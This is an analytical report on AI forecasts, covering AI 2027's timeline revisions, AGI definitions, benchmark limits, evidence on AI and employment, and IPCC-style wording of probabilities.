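The most likely year can come well before the median. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI an 8% chance of arriving in 2026, 18% in 2027, 14% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, and spreads the other 50% thinly over later decades. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is the end of 2029. The forecaster also gives an 82% chance that AGI won't arrive in 2027, so a title naming that year will most likely look wrong.

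MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, an essay published the same month by a researcher with largely the same fears, argued that *AI 2027* was unrealistically smooth because it repeatedly followed the most plausible next step. Wars, scandals and new laws can delay progress more than good luck can speed it up. The researcher predicted that people would look back on the scenario as too fast, and wished that it had warned of this somewhere more visible than a footnote.

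In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an interview from August, Lifland said the authors had tried to choose what they thought most likely for the large questions, such as timing, but then had to fill in details they knew were individually unlikely. He recalled giving only about a 10% or 20% chance to the goals the AIs end up with in the story.

A scenario isn't normally a prediction, but these authors can't fully use that defence because they called the story their "best guess" and wrote that their goal was predictive accuracy. In effect, the scenario included a forecast, and most people remembered only the year.

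### The verdicts of 2025

In November 2025, Kokotajlo wrote that progress seemed somewhat slower than in the AI 2027 scenario, and that his usual answer was now "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". Marcus, who had dismissed the scenario as "a work of fiction, not a work of science" when it came out, treated this as an admission of failure in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*. Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House policy adviser, was also angry and, by Marcus's account, felt he had been deceived. Three months earlier, David Sacks had declared the "doomer narratives" wrong. The scenario was well known in the administration, and Vice President Vance had mentioned it by name.

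The complaint is fair as far as the title goes. An official who saw a year on the cover could reasonably think the authors expected AGI that year, and would have had to read the notes to learn that they thought it more likely to come later. The authors added an explanation to the introduction on 22 November 2025, more than seven months after publication, and at least one of them has since come to prefer a title without the year.

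Marcus also made errors about dates. He wrote that Kokotajlo now agreed with him that AGI probably wouldn't arrive this decade, but Kokotajlo's median of around 2030 means roughly even odds that it would. Marcus then declared that AGI was "NOT in fact coming in Trump's second term, and never was". He gave no probability for this forecast, which runs to January 2029, and did not define AGI in that essay. The forecast is more confident than anything AI 2027 had claimed about 2027.

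Newspapers added to the confusion in January 2026 with headlines about an expert who had delayed the end of humanity. The AI Futures Project replied that "we certainly cannot confidently predict a specific year" and that several articles had compared the old most likely year with a new median. That comparison made the change look larger than it was. The authors admitted that they hadn't reported their old medians or their new most likely year very prominently. The table shows the year by which each author gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving.

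| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 (AI 2027 published) | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Kokotajlo's median forecast moved later by less than three years after the scenario came out. Lifland had already moved his forecast earlier by 29 years between 2021 and April 2025, mostly because AI kept improving faster than he expected.

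### AI 2027 at the end of 2026

The revisions soon changed direction. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that by April 2026 Kokotajlo had moved his median forecast for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and that Lifland had made a similar change. An AI counts as an automated coder if a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code.

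In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own scenario. They estimated in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, then raised this to about 75% with more data. The same group's August update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), gave a range of 70–90%.

Their grading is fairly candid about the misses. So far the scenario has been much better on technology than on politics. They judged its account of coding in early 2026 very accurate, but saw no sign that China had consolidated its AI projects, which happens by mid-2026 in the scenario. Security at AI companies was weaker than the scenario predicted. Their largest error was about public attention to AI, at least on the survey measure they had chosen.

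On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they expected the crucial step in 2027 after all. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. These figures gave an estimate that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which would put reality five months ahead of the scenario on this measure.

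All of them now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. At that point a company would do better with only AI researchers than with the best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much, so a pause would leave them untested.

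The new dates call for caution. METR would not have been surprised by any figure between 1.3 and 3 times the historical rate, and at the bottom of that range AI would account for a speed-up of only about 1.2 times. The authors wrote quickly and warned of possible errors in their modelling. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a large speed-up by November was under 4% in even their most aggressive model. Such an unlikely result is a reason to doubt the model, though it could be chance, and they have not yet worked out what was wrong with it.

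Other forecasters may also have been wrong. The Safety Report describes a pilot study in which people estimated the chance that AI would soon compress six years of progress into two, a threefold speed-up. The median AI forecasting expert gave 20% and the median superforecaster 8%. Nobody has shown that this speed-up is happening, but it is now at the edge of METR's range for one company.

The central claim of AI 2027 is about a year that hasn't begun, so the scenario has not come true. But Marcus's verdict that it had failed was premature when he gave it and looks worse now. A government that relied on him in November 2025 would have been less prepared for 2026 than one that used the scenario as a rough guide and expected developments to take somewhat longer.

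The scenario could still hurt the official assessments if 2027 passes without the events it describes. Bengio, who leads both assessments, recommended the scenario in a quotation on its front page, with the caution that "nobody has a crystal ball". Lifland is among the Safety Report's informal reviewers. Neither fact makes the Safety Report responsible for AI 2027, but a critic could easily use them to link the two.

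### What would count as AGI

Forecasters can also disagree about whether a date was right because they never agreed on what event they were predicting, and this problem is worst for AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute gave its panel an unusually careful definition. AGI would have to be commercially available, cost at most five times as much as human labour, and outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation.

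The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed, and expected this in 2050 *if it happened at all*. The institute's heading shortened this to a median forecast of AGI by 2050. After accounting for the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century, the date by which it is as likely as not falls in the late 2050s.

The AI Futures Project uses a stricter standard of skill, under which AI has to beat the *best* human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, yet gives it a 35–65% chance before 2028. The price limit and the need for a product on sale could explain only a few years of the difference, which is about thirty years. Careful definitions make it clear that the two groups disagree about the future.

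If a forecast doesn't define AGI, both sides can claim to have been right. Suppose that in January 2029 AI writes nearly all software and regularly proves new theorems, but still makes odd mistakes and can't run a small business for a month without help. People who forecast AGI by then will say it has arrived, and Marcus will be able to say that something essential is missing. Neither will have to change their mind, because nobody wrote down a test beforehand.

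Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027 may soon provide a real example. Its chief executive likens such AI to a country of geniuses in a data centre. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tried to make the prediction testable and found that even the probability Anthropic assigned to it was unclear. Some statements, such as "we expect", seemed to imply more than 50%, but others did not. The author thought the prediction would clearly have failed by the middle of 2027.

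The same author expected AI to make research engineering at the leading companies perhaps twice as fast by early 2027. If METR is right that Anthropic's overall progress has already doubled in speed, mostly because of AI, that estimate was probably too low, since engineering is only one part of overall progress. Anthropic's date may still turn out to be too early, even if its critic's estimate was too cautious.

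### When a benchmark score arrives without the effect

Forecasting a benchmark score avoids arguments over definitions, but AI can reach the score without the real-world change that people took it to indicate. METR gives several reasons why an eight-hour time horizon would not mean that AI can do a day's work in any job. Nearly all of its tasks are in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. An eight-hour task is closer to what a new hire could do in that time than to what someone who knows the project could do. The tasks also have clear instructions and can be scored automatically, and AI agents do much worse when people judge the quality of the whole result.

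The 50% success rate is also an average across tasks, and the rate on individual tasks can be very different. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Forecasters who agree about future benchmark scores can still disagree about much else. Epoch AI notes that some people expect AGI late because they think benchmarks will improve slowly, while others expect rapid improvement but don't think the scores mean much.

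The newsletter Second Thoughts objected that the 65% figure in AI 2027's first grading mainly reflected things like benchmark scores and data centres. AI 2027's own authors estimated that AI's effect on the speed of research was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. One of them replied that the leading companies' revenue, which is harder to dismiss than a test score, had since overtaken the scenario's forecast.

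Second Thoughts was right to separate progress on benchmarks from progress in real work, but the gap between them apparently justified dismissing benchmark scores for only about a year. An early study described in the Safety Report found that AI made experienced programmers 19% slower on complex tasks. A later METR study found that it made them 4–20% faster, and METR thought this was an underestimate because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. By April 2026, Anthropic's employees were reporting a fourfold speed-up in coding. That figure was probably too high, since people often overestimate their own productivity, but by November METR's estimate suggested a large effect on the company's research as a whole.

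The delay is likely to be longer outside the AI companies. Bengio and colleagues report that medical AI that matches human diagnosis in research settings often needs another three to five years for approval, integration and training before hospitals use it widely. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Alexander separates the arrival of AGI from its spread through the economy. He thinks the gap could be short because AGI could do much of its own installation, such as setting up a firm's systems and training its staff. His main reason for expecting a longer gap is regulation.

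## Claims about job losses in the next few years

A forecast that AI will eliminate jobs by a certain year depends on predictions about firms, customers and workers as well as AI capabilities, so it can be wrong even if the prediction about capabilities is right. It also seems easy to check, because governments publish an unemployment rate every month.

### From exposed jobs to lost jobs

Bengio and colleagues open their section on labour markets by writing that around 60% of jobs in advanced economies and 40% in emerging ones are exposed to general-purpose AI. Further down, they attribute these numbers to one study and explain that a job counts as highly exposed if AI can technically perform its tasks *or complement* the person doing them. The figures match a 2024 study by the International Monetary Fund, which expected about half of the exposed jobs in advanced economies to benefit.

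A job's exposure to AI describes only how much of its work AI could do. For the job to disappear, an employer also has to adopt AI, use it to replace a worker rather than help one, and have too little demand for extra output to keep everyone busy. Total employment falls only if new kinds of work don't replace the lost jobs.

Adoption alone can take years. In the US data that Bengio and colleagues cite, reported AI use ranged from 18% in the information sector to 1.4% in construction and agriculture. Angelo (2026) reports in *Anthropic just mapped out which jobs AI could potentially replace* that Anthropic's researchers found people use AI for only a fraction of the work it could already do.

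Suppose a country has 100 jobs, 60 of them exposed to AI. Employers with half of those 60 jobs adopt AI, and each of their workers then produces 25% more. (Most experiments in real workplaces have found gains of 15–30%.) The same output now takes 24 workers instead of 30.

| | Employment falls | No change | Employment rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed jobs, out of 100 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Exposed jobs where the employer adopts AI | 30 | 30 | 30 |
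| Workers needed for the same output | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Growth in demand for that output | 0% | 12.5% | 25% |
| Workers needed after demand grows | 24 | 27 | 30 |
| Jobs in new kinds of work | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Total jobs in the country | 94 | 100 | 103 |

Exposure is 60% in all three columns, so a minister can't use it to decide which column to prepare for. The number of jobs lost depends heavily on demand. If labour is the only cost and competition forces firms to pass on the whole saving, prices fall by a fifth, and customers have to buy a quarter more to keep all 30 workers employed. Demand for software could well grow that much, but demand for tax returns is unlikely to.

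The example also assumes the other employers carry on as before. But firms that adopt AI may take customers from firms that don't, and the job losses may then occur at companies that never used AI.

The effect of automating part of a job depends on which part. Bengio and colleagues report that when a machine takes over the more expert tasks, more people can do the job, so employment tends to grow and wages tend to fall. When it takes over the easier tasks, wages tend to rise and employment tends to fall.

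New work usually appears slowly. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI points out that roughly 60% of US employment in 2018 was in jobs that did not exist in 1940. This is reassuring about the long run, but the change took 78 years, so it is weak evidence about the next three years.

### Two older forecasts

In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated that 47% of US employment was at high risk of computerisation. With the help of machine-learning experts, they judged whether computers could do each of 70 occupations, then used an algorithm to extend these judgements to 702. They thought the jobs could be automated over "perhaps a decade or two", but wrote that they were not trying to estimate how many would disappear.

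Frey and Osborne estimated that 47% of US jobs were highly exposed to automation, but most people remember the figure as a forecast of job losses. Ten years later, US employers had about 20 million more people on their payrolls, which does not strictly refute an estimate of exposure. The estimate was fragile because it depended heavily on the method. In 2016, researchers writing for the OECD looked at the tasks within each job instead of treating occupations as a whole, and put the share of US jobs at high risk at 9%. This fivefold difference between methods matters more to a reader than any plausible error in the data.

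At a conference in Toronto in 2016, Geoffrey Hinton said that "people should stop training radiologists now." He said it was obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though it might take ten. Ten years have now passed. By 2025 the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had 55% more radiologists than in 2016. Hinton told The New York Times that year that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only the analysis of images, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

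Hinton mistakenly based career advice on a forecast about AI capability. Besides reading scans, radiologists talk to patients and other doctors, choose which scans to do and carry out procedures. Hospitals can also order more scans when each one takes less time to read. A medical student who followed his advice gave up a profession that was short of people for most of the next decade. Hinton is now a senior adviser to the Safety Report, so critics could quote this advice to mock its section on jobs.

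### Dario Amodei on entry-level office jobs

The best-known current forecast comes from Dario Amodei of Anthropic. On 28 May 2025, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* paraphrased him as saying that AI "could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs" and push unemployment to 10–20% in the next one to five years. It also quoted him imagining an economy that grows by 10% a year while "20% of people don't have jobs", which Axios called one very possible scenario.

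The forecast is hard to score because "could" gives no probability, even though it includes numbers and a window from May 2026 to May 2030. It also combines two claims, either of which could come true without the other. Employers could halve their entry-level white-collar jobs without much unemployment if young people found other work, and a financial crisis could push unemployment to 10% even if AI played no part. Nobody publishes an official count of entry-level white-collar jobs, so most people will judge the forecast by the unemployment rate.

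Amodei has since varied his emphasis. By May 2026 he was "changing the narrative", according to the headline of Lichtenberg (2026), *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*. A second article, Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained*, tracks the changes. In January 2026 Amodei called AI a "general labor substitute for humans". In May he suggested that if AI did 90% of a job, people would do the remaining 10% and become about ten times as productive. In June he warned that lasting job loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology".

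The May version is only slightly weaker than the earlier claim, though it sounds reassuring. If each worker produces ten times as much, customers have to buy ten times as much to keep everyone employed. If they buy only twice as much, employers need a fifth of the workers.

US unemployment fell by a tenth of a point to 4.0% in November 2026. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) attributes the fall to a shrinking labour force, which lost about 178,000 people that month and a million over the year. The rate counts people as unemployed only if they are looking for work, so it leaves out a graduate who stops looking and goes back to university. Employers also cut 6,000 jobs, when analysts had expected them to add around 90,000.

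One month of jobs data is weak evidence for or against predictions of job losses. The economist Dean Baker noted in Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026) that job growth had averaged 47,000 a month over three months, which by most estimates is enough to keep unemployment steady when net immigration is near zero.

For unemployment to reach 10% by May 2030, about 10 million more Americans would have to be out of work, in a labour force of roughly 170 million. That is around 240,000 more a month for three and a half years. Unemployment has risen faster before, from 5% to 10% in the 22 months after December 2007. Amodei's forecast could therefore still come true, but that would now take a shock on the scale of the financial crisis, and nothing of that size is visible yet. David Sacks's verdict in August 2025 that the predictions were overhyped fits the jobs data so far, though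 he gave it before the period covered by Amodei's forecast had begun.

Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, sees no significant effect of AI on the US labour market. He wrote in July 2026 that he didn't expect unemployment to be "noticeably higher a year from now", or "at least not because of AI". He and Amodei could both be right if AI has little effect on jobs by July 2027 and a large effect by 2030. But if unemployment does rise within the year, people will argue about whether AI caused it, because McCrory's prediction covers only a rise caused by AI.

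### What has happened to employment so far

The clearest sign of trouble is among young Americans. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. They ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could help with or do, then followed employment at the same firms up to June 2026.

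Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the more exposed occupations fell by about 11% after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while employment in the less exposed occupations grew by about 10%. Employment in the exposed group is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed group (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more, and the declines were largest in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks.

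The headline number in this study differs between versions. The first two versions gave 13% and 16%, using a method that adjusted for changes at each firm. The current method gives 15% for July 2025 and 19% for June 2026. Comparing the original 13% with the new 19% overstates how much the gap has grown.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no economy-wide job losses. Total employment in their sample rose by about 6%, and employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose by about 4%. The decline among young workers was also much slower than Amodei's forecast requires. It was 11% in 43 months, or about 3% a year, while halving the number of jobs in five years would take a decline of about 13% a year.

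A Danish study, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), provides a more direct test because it identifies which workers used AI. It surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 highly exposed occupations, including software development, accounting and customer support, and linked their answers to official records of earnings and hours up to December 2024. It then compared chatbot users with similar workers who hadn't adopted them. The average effects on earnings and hours were close to zero, and the data rule out average effects larger than 2%.

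Young people's employment in exposed occupations also declined in Denmark, but it fell no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others. This makes it harder to attribute the American gap to AI.

The Danish study isn't decisive, though. About 40% of workers had used chatbots even at workplaces that did nothing to promote them, so the comparison group included AI users. The study could also miss firms that stop hiring juniors because they expect AI to improve, or because a competitor that uses AI has taken their customers. Most importantly, its records stop in December 2024, when AI agents could do very little. It is strong evidence that the chatbots of 2023 and 2024 did not have large effects on the people and firms that used them, but weak evidence about the agents of 2026.

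Other studies also disagree. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) cites Johnston and Makridis, who found that employment rose on average in more exposed sectors but declined where AI replaced people more directly. It also cites a study by Chandar, one of the three Stanford researchers, that found no systematic difference between more and less exposed occupations in a national household survey.

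The effects are easier to see in narrow kinds of work. Bengio and colleagues describe an online freelance platform where writing jobs fell by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2% within four months of ChatGPT's release. In another study, demand for freelance writing and translation fell sharply after the release, while demand for machine-learning programming rose by 24%.

### Why nobody can yet settle the cause

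Researchers have no agreed measure of jobs lost to AI. They track employment, hiring, hours, earnings or unemployment, and most rely on estimates of exposure because they lack data on who uses AI. McCrory found no relative rise in unemployment among workers whose tasks people automate with Claude, while the Stanford team found a large gap in young people's employment. Both results can be correct, since a student who never gets a first job in programming may become a teacher instead of an unemployed programmer.

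The same possibility complicates the 19% figure. If 100 young people work in exposed occupations and 100 in other occupations, and five switch from exposed work to other work, the groups become 95 and 105. The exposed group is then almost 10% behind, although everyone still has a job. Such switching may explain some of the American gap, but it can't explain all of it, because total employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the sample fell by about 2% while employment in every older group grew.

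Nobody can observe the same economy without AI. ChatGPT appeared while US interest rates were rising steeply, just after technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic. *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), the Stanford team's reply to critics, argues that interest rates poorly explain a decline that falls so heavily on entry-level hiring. The gap has also kept widening long after rates peaked.

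The timing of the declines remains a problem for attributing them to AI. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) states the objection in its title, and the Stanford team acknowledges that some of the divergence in its own data began earlier. The gap also shrinks when they account for education, and it is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen write in their summary for general readers, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), that they cannot yet say definitively whether AI is the cause. AI probably explains part of the gap, since the declines closely follow automated tasks, but any estimate of how much would be a guess.

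Counting layoffs that employers blame on AI does not help much in judging these predictions. The Miami Herald's *Anthropic CEO makes shocking admission about AI* reports nearly 55,000 such layoffs in the United States in 2025, citing the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. That was less than 5% of the job cuts the firm counted that year. Some of those employers may have cut jobs because they had overhired or lost sales, and blamed AI because that explanation would please investors. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI calls such exaggerated claims "AI washing" and considers the problem particularly acute in the current wave of layoffs.

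The count can also be too low. If employers mainly respond to AI by not hiring, as the American payroll data suggest, they have no layoffs to announce.

Better data would narrow the disagreement. The UN panel wants national statistical offices to update their methods and AI developers to give those offices more access. Anthropic's *A policy framework for AI’s impact on work* (2026) likewise lists the ability to see disruption as it develops among the foundations of any policy. Until better data exist, two careful economists could disagree about whether a rise in unemployment in 2028 confirmed a forecast.

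### Forecasts of AI's effect on growth

Economists disagree even more about growth, with forecasts that the UN panel says "span an order of magnitude". At the low end, Daron Acemoglu of MIT expects AI to add less than 1% over ten years to total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. In intermediate forecasts, AI raises gross domestic product by 5–7% over the same period.

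The panel describes a scenario of full automation in which output rises about tenfold, real wages fall sharply, and labour's share of income drops from around 60% towards zero. A tenfold rise is an increase of 900%, so "an order of magnitude" describes the first two estimates but is far from the third.

After stressing this spread, the panel quotes the median of a large survey of economists and other forecasters, roughly 1.2% a year by 2030. The panel's main text describes this figure as AI's contribution to US productivity growth, but its footnote describes it as total productivity growth. If productivity would have grown by 1% a year without AI, the footnote's version leaves AI contributing 0.2 percentage points a year, about three times Acemoglu's upper limit of 0.07, while the main text's version is about 17 times that limit.

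According to the footnote, most of the survey's disagreement about jobs is between experts who assume the same rate of AI progress. They differ about how the economy will respond, so even a perfect forecast of AI capabilities would leave most of that disagreement unresolved.

In the online model that accompanies Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* (September 2026), unemployment in 2030 stays within its historical range even if AI roughly doubles the normal rate of growth. Knowledge workers' wages and job prospects suffer only if growth is faster than any in economic history. This offers limited reassurance because the historical range is wide. US unemployment reached 10% in 2009 and almost 15% in April 2020, so the lower half of Amodei's predicted range would fit inside it.

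Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) presented these as possible paths and reported that the next year or two could show which one the economy is on. The National, a United Arab Emirates newspaper, gave Jassem's (2026) story a more alarming headline, *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs*, and the full version adds "in four years". The number presumably comes from the extreme case. Someone who read only the headline would learn the share and the date, but not that job losses on that scale would have to come with unprecedented growth.

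### What critics could quote in 2028

If employment has fallen sharply by 2028 and most people blame AI, critics of the Safety Report could quote its executive summary, which states that early evidence shows "no effect on overall employment". The section on employment is only sometimes more careful. In one place it reports no *discernible* relationship, which allows for an effect too small to detect, but in another it states that AI adoption and exposure "had no effect on aggregate employment". Critics could also quote the remark that there "may still be plentiful employment opportunities" even if AI advances significantly. The Safety Report bases this remark on earlier technologies and immediately gives the opposite view, but a hostile reader would stop before reaching that view.

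The UN panel's position would probably be harder to defend if millions of people had been displaced. Its advice to think about tasks, new work and job quality "rather than simple displacement" would look complacent. The panel also describes the Danish results as near-zero *macroeconomic* effects, although Humlum and Vestergaard compared workers and workplaces, not whole economies. Its best defence would be its warning that weak effects now "do not rule out large future ones", but few people will find that warning because it comes at the end of a long, technical paragraph about growth.

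If employment held up over the next few years, critics would cite the estimate that 60% of jobs are exposed to AI, much as they did with Frey and Osborne's 47%. They might also cite the Safety Report's statement that AI "will likely automate a wide range of cognitive tasks". Neither is a prediction of job losses, and AI could well automate those tasks without reducing employment. The UN panel's scenario of collapsing wages would also be easy to ridicule, even though the panel never called it likely.

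Readers can find some errors without waiting for a predicted date to pass. The UN panel's executive summary compares jobs in 2018 with those in 1945, while the body of the report says 1940, which is almost certainly right because it was a census year. The summary also omits that the figure is for the United States. The Safety Report's summary gives writing as an example of an occupation with declining demand for early-career workers, but the study of writers in its main text covers freelancers of any age on one platform. These errors are minor and don't affect either report's conclusions, but a non-expert could find them in an afternoon, as with the contradiction in the glacier paragraph.

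On the main question, the Safety Report is safer and more useful. It gives no number for future job losses, and it explains that economists disagree because they make different assumptions about whether AI will eventually do nearly all tasks more cheaply than people and whether enough new work will appear. An official can watch for both. Until the UN panel corrects either its text or its footnote, nobody can say what productivity figure in 2030 would prove its survey median wrong, even though the median looks more precise.

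## How to word a dated or numerical claim

The UN panel could make its productivity figure checkable by saying whether 1.2% a year means total growth or only AI's contribution. Many weak claims about the future need only a small fix like this. Climate scientists have developed rules for wording such claims, and psychologists have tested several of them on thousands of people. The tests mostly used statements about the climate, unemployment and the pandemic, but the main results probably carry over to AI because readers struggled largely with probability itself.

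### Words with fixed probabilities

The *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) assigns fixed probability ranges to seven everyday phrases. "Virtually certain" means 99–100%, "very likely" 90–100%, "likely" 66–100%, "about as likely as not" 33–66%, "unlikely" 0–33%, "very unlikely" 0–10% and "exceptionally unlikely" 0–1%.

If a report gives its probability words fixed meanings, outsiders can check its accuracy. For example, if "likely" means a probability of at least about two-thirds and the report calls 50 outcomes "likely", about 33 or more should happen. Ten that didn't happen would be consistent with that rating.

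The IPCC has a separate scale for confidence, which runs from very low to very high and reflects how good the evidence is and how far experts agree. Confidence and probability can differ. Rolling two sixes with a pair of fair dice is very unlikely, at 1 in 36, and anyone can say so with very high confidence. Someone who gives even odds on a match between two teams he has never seen should have very little confidence in that probability.

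The InterAcademy Council used the dice example to argue that a confidence rating adds nothing once authors have given a probability. The confidence and probability scales were also easy to confuse in 2007, because "very high confidence" meant at least a 9 in 10 chance of being correct. According to the IPCC's *Annex A* (2010), which compares the old guidance with the new, the panel kept the confidence scale but removed its numbers. It also followed the council's advice on probabilities by telling authors to give a probability only when their confidence is high or very high.

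Applied strictly to AI, that last rule would remove most published probabilities, since the evidence is thin and experts disagree by decades. That seems too strict for a field where governments have to decide soon. But authors can still follow its reasoning by making each statement as precise as the evidence allows and no more. Mastrandrea and colleagues advise authors who don't know whether something will rise or fall to explain what it depends on. If they know the direction but not the size, they should state the direction. With better evidence they can give an order of magnitude, then a range, then a probability, and finally a full distribution.

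Different AI claims call for different levels of precision. Economists disagree about whether AI will raise or lower total employment by 2030, so a report should mostly explain what could cause either outcome. Forecasters can give a full probability distribution for next year's score on a particular benchmark. A report that worded both claims the same way would be too precise about jobs or needlessly vague about benchmarks.

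The guidance also covers how a group should reach its number. Groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, and they stick too closely to figures from earlier editions. Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest that each author write down a private estimate before the discussion starts. For an AI panel, this takes an hour or so and leaves a record of how much the authors disagreed.

### What readers make of the words

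Readers may not use the definitions a report gives for its terms. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, asked 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois to read 13 sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report, a few slightly altered, and estimate what probability the IPCC meant. Some volunteers saw only the words, some could also open the IPCC's table of definitions, and others saw a numerical range next to each term.

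| Term | IPCC meaning | Median estimate, no numbers in the sentence | Median estimate, numbers in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | over 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | over 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | under 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | under 10% | 33% | 17% |

Without numbers, the median volunteer gave "unlikely" and "very unlikely" the same probability, and a quarter of volunteers took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. Letting them look up the IPCC's definitions helped only slightly, so a page of definitions at the front of a report is not enough. Printing the numbers in the sentence worked better, but it only reduced the share of estimates outside the IPCC's range from 53% to 41%.

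Readers tend to interpret verbal probabilities as closer to 50% than the writer intended. They take "very likely" to mean something less certain, and "very unlikely" to mean something much more probable. This matters a great deal for AI, where many of the most serious outcomes have low estimated probabilities. If a panel puts a catastrophe at 5% and calls it "very unlikely", the median reader may think the chance is one in three. Authors should always include a number when they describe a small probability.

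The same pattern appears outside Illinois. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarises a later study with almost 11,000 responses from 25 samples in 17 languages. Readers in every sample interpreted the terms as closer to 50% than intended, and putting numbers beside the words helped in all of them. The numbers also made interpretations more consistent across languages, which is a strong reason for a UN body to use them.

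Budescu also wants the IPCC to change its definitions of words like "likely" to match ordinary usage. When his team derived new ranges from American answers and tested them on British and Australian ones, about 40% of estimates fell in the right range, compared with 26% for the IPCC's own ranges. He suggests that "likely" might run from 60% to 85%. An AI panel has no old definitions to preserve, so it could adopt these, but officials who also read climate reports would then see two official meanings of "likely". The choice matters much less if the numbers appear every time such a word is used.

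*Maintaining Credibility When Communicating Uncertainty* found no difference in credibility, before the outcome was known, between experts who used words, numbers or both. The experiments on volcanoes and stocks showed that once the outcome is known, numbers protect an expert's credibility if an "unlikely" event has happened, but not if a "likely" one hasn't.

### Ranges, and whether they cost trust

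Many scientists and journalists worry that admitting uncertainty makes people trust them less. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this on 1,122 people. Each read a short text about British unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. The text gave a figure alone, with a range, or with a remark that it was uncertain and "could be somewhat higher or lower".

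Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, ran a similar test with 2,309 British adults in May 2020. Half read an estimate of current daily deaths from COVID-19. The other half read a forecast of about 591 deaths a day for the following week, and some versions of it included a range from 371 to 1,081. The table gives average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

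| | Figure alone | Figure with a range | Figure with "some uncertainty" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the number, 2020 experiment | 4.52 | 4.31 | 3.51 |
| Trust in the report's writers, 2020 experiment | 4.55 | 4.58 | 4.19 |
| Trust in the number, COVID-19 deaths | 4.12 | 4.23 | 3.76 |

In both experiments, giving a range barely lowered trust in the number, while a vague admission of uncertainty clearly lowered it. In the COVID-19 test, neither version changed trust in the people who produced the figure, and the results were the same whether the figure described the present or the future. Van der Bles and colleagues also tried a range in a live BBC News story about unemployment. Among the 1,531 readers who answered, it did not reduce trust in the figure or in the statisticians. Adding only the word "estimated" had no effect in their experiments, because people didn't notice that it expressed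 doubt.

The evidence is mixed. Kerr and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people who saw a range for future COVID-19 deaths expressed less trust in scientists. Their own larger survey, of 10,519 people in 12 countries, found that a range slightly lowered trust in the number but did not significantly lower trust in its source. Ranges did not raise trust in any of their experiments. An author should therefore give a range because it informs the reader, and should not expect it to increase trust.

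Trust in a prediction can also depend on what its range leaves out. In *Acknowledging uncertainty impacts public acceptance of climate scientists’ predictions*, Howe, MacInnis and colleagues (2019) showed predictions of sea-level rise to a representative sample of Americans. Adding both a best and a worst case increased trust in the scientists, but adding only the worst case did not. The researchers' account for a wider audience, *Can acknowledging uncertainty make scientists more persuasive?*, reports that the gain disappeared when the scientists also admitted that storm surges could cause unpredictable damage.

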